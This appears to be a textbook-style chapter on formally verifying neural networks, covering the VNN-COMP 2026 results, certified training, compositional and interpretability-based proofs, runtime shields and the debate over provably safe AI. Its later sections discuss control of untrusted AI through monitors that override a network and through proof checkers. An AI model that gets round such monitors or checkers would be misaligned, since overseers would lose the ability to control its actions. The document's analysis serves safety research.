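No particular number of parameters (weights and biases) marks the limit of verification. In the July 2026 round of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition between network verifiers, PyRAT proved 15 of 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but none of the 68 true properties of a network with 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved both sets completely. Time limits explain part of the difference in PyRAT's results, since the verifiers had 20 minutes for each VGG16 property and less than half a minute for each of the others. Some of the VGG16 properties also let only a single pixel change, whereas those for the small network concern the stability of a quadrotor over whole regions of its six-dimensional state space.

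### How the competition works

The competition grew out of a 2019 workshop and has taken place every year since 2020, according to the VNN-COMP website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Researchers propose problems in sets, and the time limits in each set should total no more than six hours.

The organisers run every verifier on rented computers. Each team chooses one of three machines that cost about the same. One has 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, and the other two have fewer cores and a graphics processor. In 2026, ten of the 13 verifiers ran on the machine with the larger graphics processor.

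A verifier gets 10 points for a correct answer, none for running out of time and a penalty of 150 for an incorrect answer, so guessing raises its score only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are right. The best verifier on each set of problems then scores 100 and the others get a proportional share, so a set of 12 counts as much as a set of 1,080.

If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, so a false proof is penalised only if somebody finds a counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample that works only within a small numerical tolerance still earns points but no longer counts against a proof, so both verifiers can score on the same problem. On one set of 50 problems, the organisers credited α,β-CROWN with 34 proofs and PyRAT with 17 counterexamples, a total of 51, so at least one problem was credited both ways.

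### The 2026 results

The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, each of which at least half of the participants had voted to include. These are the results for six of the verifiers, as given in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*:

| Verifier | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
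| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% | 0 |
| SuperSimple (ninth) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |

α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven verifiers and NeuralSAT came second. NeuralSAT would have finished third in 2026 without its incorrect answers, which cost it all its points on two sets. (The last column also counts reported violations without a valid counterexample.)

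Vibecheck was a new tool that a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Most of its methods were already known, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programs and optimised linear bounds, but the team thinks its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors may be new.

α,β-CROWN solved every problem in safeNLP, a set about classifying sentences that contains almost a third of the problems. Without safeNLP, its share of solved problems falls to 90.9%. It solved every problem in 13 of the 24 sets, and 190 of the 209 problems it failed to solve come from five sets of image classifiers. It also solved all 245 problems in a second track.

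### What makes a problem hard

The table lists α,β-CROWN's results on half of the sets, roughly in order of the size of their largest network:

| Set | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability (lsnc) | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
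| Images, three kinds of training (CORA) | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Camera movement (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Two-level lattice networks (TLL) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
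| Image generators (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are among the smallest networks in the table and have the most unsolved problems. Five verifiers solved every problem for the lattice networks, which have up to 67 million parameters, though most of these are zero and each network has only two inputs.

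The number of inputs fits the results better. In the twelve sets where every network has at most 800 inputs, α,β-CROWN solved 1,966 of 1,968 problems. In the eleven sets with larger inputs, it solved 1,078 of 1,285, or 84%. (One more set mixes small and large inputs.) If there are few inputs, a verifier can split the input region itself. Only the inputs that can vary matter, though. In one set about distorted digits, the networks have 792 inputs, but the image stays fixed and only a short code describing the distortion varies. The number of inputs may also not be the cause of the difference, because most of the larger-input sets consist of image classifiers, and their problems were often chosen to be hard.

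Comparisons between similar networks give better evidence. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers with a method that rewards tight bounds. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images | Allowed change per colour value | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
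| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Widening the network more than doubled the undecided share at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255, so increasing size sometimes, but not always, makes verification harder. At 2/255, the verifier also can't establish which of the two networks is more robust. If every undecided image turned out to be robust, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of images and the standard one on 72.6%.

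A larger allowed change also went with fewer undecided images, whereas in the ACAS Xu experiment larger neighbourhoods took far longer to verify. The results may differ because the ACAS Xu experiment used a single network, while Kaulen trained a separate network for each size of change. Training for 8/255 lowered accuracy by at least 26 percentage points and probably left fewer neurons able to switch, although the results don't include a count of these unstable neurons.

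Unstable neurons are the best-supported cause of difficulty in verification. Relusplitter destabilises neurons without changing what a network computes, so neither the inputs nor the property can explain the added difficulty. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems in the 2026 Relusplitter set, while PyRAT solved 78% and NNV 48%. These totals mix original and rewritten networks, so they don't show how much harder the rewritten networks are to verify.

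The types of function in a network also matter, but less predictably. If we leave out the problems with known counterexamples, α,β-CROWN proved 62% of the properties of the vision transformers and 76% of those of the CIFAR-100 classifiers. The classifiers have the same number of inputs as the transformers and at least 30 times as many parameters. The two sets also differ in training, so attention may not be the only reason for the transformers' lower rate. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 problems about power grids, although those networks contain sines and products.

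No verifier proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. These networks use the sign function, which returns only −1 or 1. Its graph is flat except for a jump at zero, so an attack can't use its gradient to move the input toward a counterexample. α,β-CROWN still found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck found 22, PyRAT found one, and the other verifiers found none.

### How the problems were chosen

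The share of solved problems doesn't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on an arbitrary network. Several authors removed problems that were too easy. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets, the α,β-CROWN team left out images that plain CROWN could verify. α,β-CROWN decided 95% of Kaulen's 60,000 original problems, many trivially because the network misclassified the unaltered image. For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 problems, including 18 that had exceeded the 1,000-second limit. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the 60 with about six minutes for each.

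Kaulen also entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, to see which problems need advanced methods. It runs a standard attack and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without any splitting. It solved 149 of the 150 problems in a malware set, which suggests this set is now too easy to be useful for comparing good verifiers. It proved nothing in the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets. Overall, it found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the advanced methods are mainly useful for proving properties.

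Other choices make the results look better. Many sets contain networks trained to resist attacks or to have tight bounds. The CIFAR-100 classifiers, for example, were trained with CROWN bounds. An ordinary network of the same size would probably be much harder to verify. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 24 sets, though Vibecheck's similar results suggest that the choice of sets doesn't by itself explain α,β-CROWN's success. Developers can also tune their verifiers to each set, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists less tuning as a goal for future rounds.

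Removing problems with known counterexamples can also hide mistakes. The vision-transformer set excludes nearly all such problems, and a verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. The organisers counted ACT's answers as correct because nobody had a counterexample. But ACT proved just 35 properties of the CIFAR-100 classifiers, compared with α,β-CROWN's 127, so its perfect result on transformers may be unsound, as Marabou's was in 2023.

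### Why one verifier may not be enough

An overall ranking doesn't show which verifier is best for a particular network. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many problems that the other could not.

Similarly, in 2026 nnenum came eleventh overall but solved every problem in two sets, one about the remaining life of aircraft components and one about a controller for taxiing aircraft. On Kaulen's 60 problems, NeuralSAT solved 20 and Vibecheck 33, but NeuralSAT proved at least two properties that Vibecheck did not, one of them in 82 seconds. Vibecheck took four seconds to find a counterexample that α,β-CROWN missed.

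Running several verifiers can therefore settle more properties than running one. The benefit over running α,β-CROWN alone may now be small, since α,β-CROWN solved at least as many problems as any other verifier in 22 of the 24 sets. The exceptions were TinyImageNet, where Vibecheck solved one more, and the vision transformers, where ACT scored higher because of its doubtful proofs.

### The distance to a deployed language model

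GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as the larger of the two networks in the vision-transformer set. It has 96 layers, compared with two or three in the vision transformers. Its longest input, 2,048 tokens, becomes about 25 million numbers, compared with 3,072 for the vision transformers.

The range of inputs is a bigger obstacle. The properties of the vision transformers let each colour value change by up to 1/255, but the user of a language model can type anything. GPT-3 has about 50,000 possible tokens at each position, which gives more than 10^9,600 possible inputs of full length. A proof about small changes to one prompt would cover almost none of them.

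In the competition, safeNLP comes closest to a chatbot. One of its two networks should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions. To state a property, the authors started with a sentence and generated variants with the same meaning, partly with a language model. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, turned the variants into vectors, which the authors reduced to 30 numbers each. The property holds if the network gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing these vectors.

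The verifier checks only the final classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, and treats Sentence-BERT's output as given. Because the embedding gap also applies here, a new way of asking the same question may fall outside the box, and the 662 counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence.

Even a much faster verifier would need a mathematically stated property to prove. "The answer stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255" is easy to write as inequalities. Nobody knows how to do this for "the model never gives dangerous advice", because danger depends on what the words mean and who reads them. VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the competition's language for properties, allows non-linear arithmetic and properties that compare several networks or several runs of one network, but its statements are still about numbers, so someone first has to express the requirement that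 way.

One way around this is to use a second network to judge the output. The image-generator set works similarly. A generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the request. If the second network misjudges the distance, the property can hold even when the picture is wrong. A proof that a judge network never rates a language model's answers as dangerous would have the same weakness, because it wouldn't cover dangers the judge fails to detect.

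## Ways to make verification cheaper

Besides building faster verifiers, engineers can reduce the work a proof requires by training a network to be easier to verify, verifying it in parts, or using an explanation of how it works to shorten the proof. They can also leave the network unverified and prove that a smaller component keeps the whole system safe.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

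Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, which measures how wrong its scores are on the training examples. Adversarial training first uses an attack to alter each example, then reduces the loss on the altered copy. The resulting networks resist attacks well, but verifiers can prove very little about them. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained such a network. It classified 88.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and 72.4% when a strong set of attacks could change each colour value by up to 2/255. But the verifier α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds for each photograph, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten.

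In 2018, Sven Gowal and colleagues proposed passing intervals through the network during training and calculating the loss from the worst scores the intervals allow. Training this way directly improves a bound that a verifier can later use.

The two-neuron network shows both the benefit and the drawback of this training. Suppose the network answers "high" when y is at least 1, and each coordinate of the input (1, 0) can move by up to 0.4. The true minimum of y is 1.2, so the answer can't change. Interval arithmetic shows only that each sum inside a ReLU is at least 0.2, so y is at least 0.4, which is too low to prove that the answer stays "high". Training can tighten the interval by shrinking the weights on x₂. If they reach zero, the network becomes y = 2·ReLU(x₁), and intervals give the exact minimum of 1.2. But the output no longer depends on x₂. At (0, 1) the original network answers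 "high", because y = 1, and the new one answers "low". If "high" was correct, the training has introduced an error there.

Training with interval bounds has produced the best networks, even though these bounds are the loosest. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains that the loss from interval bounds is smoother and therefore easier to minimise.

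Newer methods combine attacks with intervals. The true worst-case loss lies between the loss on an attacked example, which may miss the worst change, and the interval loss, which usually exaggerates it. A method called MTL-IBP minimises a mixture of the two:

(1 − α) · attack loss + α · interval loss.

Lowering α improves ordinary accuracy. In tests by Melis and colleagues, it also improved certified accuracy (the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust) up to a point, but lowering α further made certified accuracy fall sharply. Two methods from 2026 also train the network to match an adversarially trained "teacher" network. CC-Dist, by De Palma, matches the values that enter the teacher's last layer, and AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, matches the teacher's output probabilities.

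The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. The last row is for the standard-width networks that Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition, also with MTL-IBP.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 88.7 / about 0 | 73.6 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 |
| Intervals only | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
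| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| MTL-IBP, Kaulen's networks | 83.5 / 66.0 | 57.2 / 35.5 | 41.2 / 27.8 |

Each zero in the first row comes from a test on ten images. De Palma tested similar networks on 500 images and certified 1.2%, 0% and 17.4% of them, so the last zero may be much too low.

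The differences between the newer methods are small and depend on tuning. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist, it certified 59.8% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 64.6% for De Palma's own network. Kaulen's networks did better than the other MTL-IBP networks in every column, although the training method was the same.

At a distance of 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly risen since the 2018 method, while ordinary accuracy has gained up to nine percentage points. SortNet, an architecture whose output can never change by more than its input, reaches 40.4% certified accuracy, so ReLU networks may be part of the obstacle. The loss of ordinary accuracy is also largest at this distance, where AD-CERT scored 20 percentage points below its teacher. On ImageNet images of 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's best method averaged 28.6% ordinary and 14.1% certified accuracy.

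Certified training can leave a network with fewer unstable neurons, according to *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026). In one of its tests on 200 photographs, α,β-CROWN proved 39.5% robust at 2/255, and the same percentage withstood an attack, so no image remained undecided. But the network classified only 54% of unaltered photographs correctly. More accurate networks leave more work for the verifier, as Kaulen's wide network did at the same distance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* warns that verification is becoming the bottleneck for certified training, because better training is of little use if proving the result takes too much computation.

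### Proving a network in parts

Engineers often verify large systems in parts by assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that one part guarantees some condition A, and that the other part satisfies the required property whenever A holds. Together, the two proofs show that the whole system satisfies the property. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed this for machines that contain neural networks and identified choosing A as the main challenge.

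Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) apply the rule inside a single network in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. Their tool, CoVeNN, cuts the network between layers and uses an existing verifier on each part. The condition A is a range for each value that crosses the cut. In their worked example, two values cross it:

1. The verifier proves that the first value lies between −5 and 5 and the second between −10 and 10. These ranges are too wide to prove the property for the second part.
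2. CoVeNN searches for the extreme values on actual inputs and finds −2 to 2 and −4 to 4. These ranges are probably too narrow to be true for every input.
3. It tries ranges in between, −3 to 3 and −5 to 5. The verifier can't prove them, but its bounds show how far each has to be widened. The result is −4 to 4 and −7 to 7.
4. With these ranges, the verifier proves the property for the second part.

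Splitting the network mainly saves memory, since the graphics processor holds only one part at a time. Duong and colleagues tested seven networks with 20 properties each, on a processor with 24 gigabytes of memory and a limit of one hour per property. NeuralSAT alone proved 14 of the 140 properties and α,β-CROWN alone proved 11, and both often ran out of memory. CoVeNN proved 95 with NeuralSAT as its verifier and 59 with α,β-CROWN. Without adjusting ranges, it proved 45. The deepest network had 110 layers and 706,000 parameters. CoVeNN split it into three parts and proved 13 of its 20 properties, while the verifiers alone proved none.

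The comparison favours CoVeNN somewhat, because the networks were chosen to be deep and α,β-CROWN lacked good support for one type of layer in three of them. CoVeNN also can't report a counterexample, so it returns "unknown" when it fails to prove a property.

A more basic weakness is that the ranges, like all intervals, don't record how values depend on each other. If we cut the two-neuron network just after its ReLUs, no adjustment of the ranges can prove y ≤ 2.5. The condition f₁ + f₂ ≤ 2 would prove it, but CoVeNN doesn't search for conditions that link several values.

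The same reasoning can connect a proof about a network to a proof about the machine around it, as VerSAILLE does when it reuses a safety proof for a cruise control. The two proofs usually come from different tools, and someone who copies the property from one tool to the other can make a mistake. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes Vehicle, a language in which an engineer writes the property only once. Vehicle then translates it into a loss function for training, queries for the verifier Marabou, and code for the proof assistant Agda, where the engineer can complete the system proof.

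### Shortening a proof by understanding the network

A verifier normally treats a network's weights as arbitrary numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of the learned algorithm to shorten proofs.

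Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. The property to be proved is a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Because the number of inputs is finite, a brute-force proof can run the network on every one.

They found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one and then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so a proof can concentrate on sequences with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number (where the network produces its answer) and one other. This leaves at most 64³ combinations, or about 262,000. A shorter proof also uses the pattern in the attention weights.

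| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| At most three values | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also uses the attention pattern | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The third takes 16 times fewer operations than the second but loses another 25 points.

The loss comes from whatever the explanation leaves out. In the attention scores, the main pattern is about 600 times stronger than the next one, so the rest looks like small noise. The actual noise does little harm, but a proof that doesn't describe it has to assume the worst case, and these worst cases add up across the network's components. One version of the proof that handled the noise crudely could guarantee only 0.0003% accuracy. Gross and colleagues call this accumulation the key challenge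 for the method, and it is likely to be worse in networks with more components.

The shorter proofs are unnecessary for this task, because a modern graphics processor can carry out 2⁴⁷ operations in less than a minute. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than 10¹⁸ inputs, but the second proof would need only about six times as much computation. Sampling would also still need little computation, but the compact proof adds certainty. It also provides a test of the explanation, because Gross and colleagues found some evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds.

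*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this second purpose, to judge how accurate and simple an explanation is. It cites two further studies that use the method, Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025). To prove anything similar about a large language model, researchers would need a far more complete explanation of it than they have.

### Guarding the network while it runs

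A system with an unverified network can still be safe if a verified component can override the network. The cruise control from the earlier example could have a monitor that checks the gap once per second. If the gap is no more than v + v²/10 metres, the monitor applies the brakes, whatever the network's output. The proof covers only this rule and the motion of the cars, so the network can be any size.

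*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods for building shields, which are monitors that enforce safety at runtime. For systems with finitely many states, a program can construct the shield from a model of the environment. The program marks every unsafe state, then every state where all available actions might lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until no new states qualify. The shield then allows any action that can't lead to a marked state and blocks the others or replaces them with safe ones.

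In one study that Könighofer and colleagues describe, Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for 31 Atari games and built shields that checked a limited number of steps ahead. The shielded programs were the safest available for these games at the time.

Shields for large environments take a long time to compute and need a lot of storage. A program can instead analyse the next few steps while the system runs, but the analysis has no guaranteed time limit, so this approach suits only systems that can wait. For continuous systems, no algorithm can always find the most permissive monitor. Practical alternatives, such as simple barrier functions, block some safe actions.

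If the environment is random, a shield can block actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, but this doesn't necessarily limit the total risk. Suppose the shield for the docking robot calculates each action's risk assuming that the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. One slow attempt followed by fast ones has a risk of 5.1%, so a threshold of 6% allows the slow attempt. But the robot can choose a slow attempt every time, and its total risk is then 10%.

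A monitor also depends on its model of the environment. The rule v + v²/10 assumes that the car can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. Suppose ice halves this deceleration when the closing speed is 10 metres per second and the gap is 21 metres. The rule still lets the network keep its speed for another second. The gap is then 11 metres, but stopping on the ice takes 20, so the car hits the one in front at almost 7 metres per second. A monitor may detect that the road doesn't match the model, but by then the proof no longer applies. The fallback, braking, must also be possible and safe whenever the monitor triggers it.

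### Can proof make advanced AI safe?

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) point out that a proof about an AI system has the form "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." The system can therefore still cause harm if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. For example, a robot vacuum required to collect as much dirt as possible can empty its container and collect the same dirt again. The right requirement is a clean floor. No proof can show in general that a requirement is the right one, because there is no formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with.

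Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only way to control AI that is more capable than people. Their argument relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. An untrusted AI could write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and a short, trusted checker would reject the program if the proof was invalid. Even a very capable AI can't construct a valid proof of a false statement. They also suggest converting what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, which is easier to verify, and building hardware that runs only programs with the required proofs.

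*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, turns this idea into a general framework. Its co-authors include Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as Wing and Seshia. The framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

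The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, and each part can be more or less rigorous.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. A guarantee about the world is only as reliable as the model used to prove it, and he argues that the most serious threats from AI involve processes too complex to model well enough. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, researchers would need a reliable model of what it does in the human body. Dickson adds that nobody can measure the starting conditions completely, and that more capable AI is unlikely to remove these obstacles soon.

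Supporters of guaranteed safe AI, including Nora Ammann, another co-author of the paper, reply that a model doesn't have to be exact or cover the whole world. Engineers can make deliberately cautious assumptions and limit the first applications to areas they understand well. In the cruise-control example, a designer who doesn't know the state of the road can assume the weaker braking. The car must then keep a gap of more than 30 metres instead of 20 at the same speed, but the proof covers both dry and icy roads.

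This answers Dickson's objection where engineers know a useful limit on what can happen, as they do for braking distances or the load on a power line. It is much less convincing for an AI that talks to people. If a cautious model allows for any reaction to a text, almost any text might lead to harm, and the verifier would have to reject it. A less cautious model needs a reliable limit on how people react, and nobody has one. So far, the dispute is therefore mostly about how many important uses of AI have effects that engineers can reliably limit.

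Systems that modify themselves add a logical difficulty. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Russell and colleagues note that an AI therefore can't use the obvious method to verify a successor that reasons in much the same way. It may still be able to prove narrower properties, such as a limit on one of the successor's outputs.

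### What becomes cheaper when AI writes the proofs

Writing a formal proof by hand can take years. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel that Russell and colleagues cite as an example of successful verification, spent about 20 person-years on the proof and its tools. AI systems that write proofs can reduce this work, and their mistakes do little harm if a proof assistant checks every step.

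AI can also reduce the effort of building verifiers, as it did for the team that wrote Vibecheck with Claude Code. But Vibecheck's clean record in the 2026 competition is weaker evidence than proofs that an independent program has checked, because a false proof can go unnoticed in the competition.

The search over unstable neurons is harder to avoid. AI may find better places to split a problem or better cutting planes, which could shorten many proofs. But deciding whether a ReLU network is locally robust is co-NP-complete. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt, some true robustness properties therefore have no short proof for AI to find. AI could help train a different network whose robustness has a short proof, but with the loss of accuracy that certified training already involves.

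World models depend on measurements. An AI can propose equations for a car on ice, but someone still has to test the brakes to check them. For image classifiers, even the set of inputs that matter is unclear. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a property should cover the inputs a network will receive in use, but this set usually has no precise mathematical definition, so engineers use small regions around the training examples instead.

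AI can draft specifications too, but a proof checker can't check whether a draft matches what the engineer meant. Russell and colleagues note that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. If an AI writes y ≤ 25 where the engineer wanted y ≤ 2.5, the specification is easier to prove, and the checker accepts the proof.
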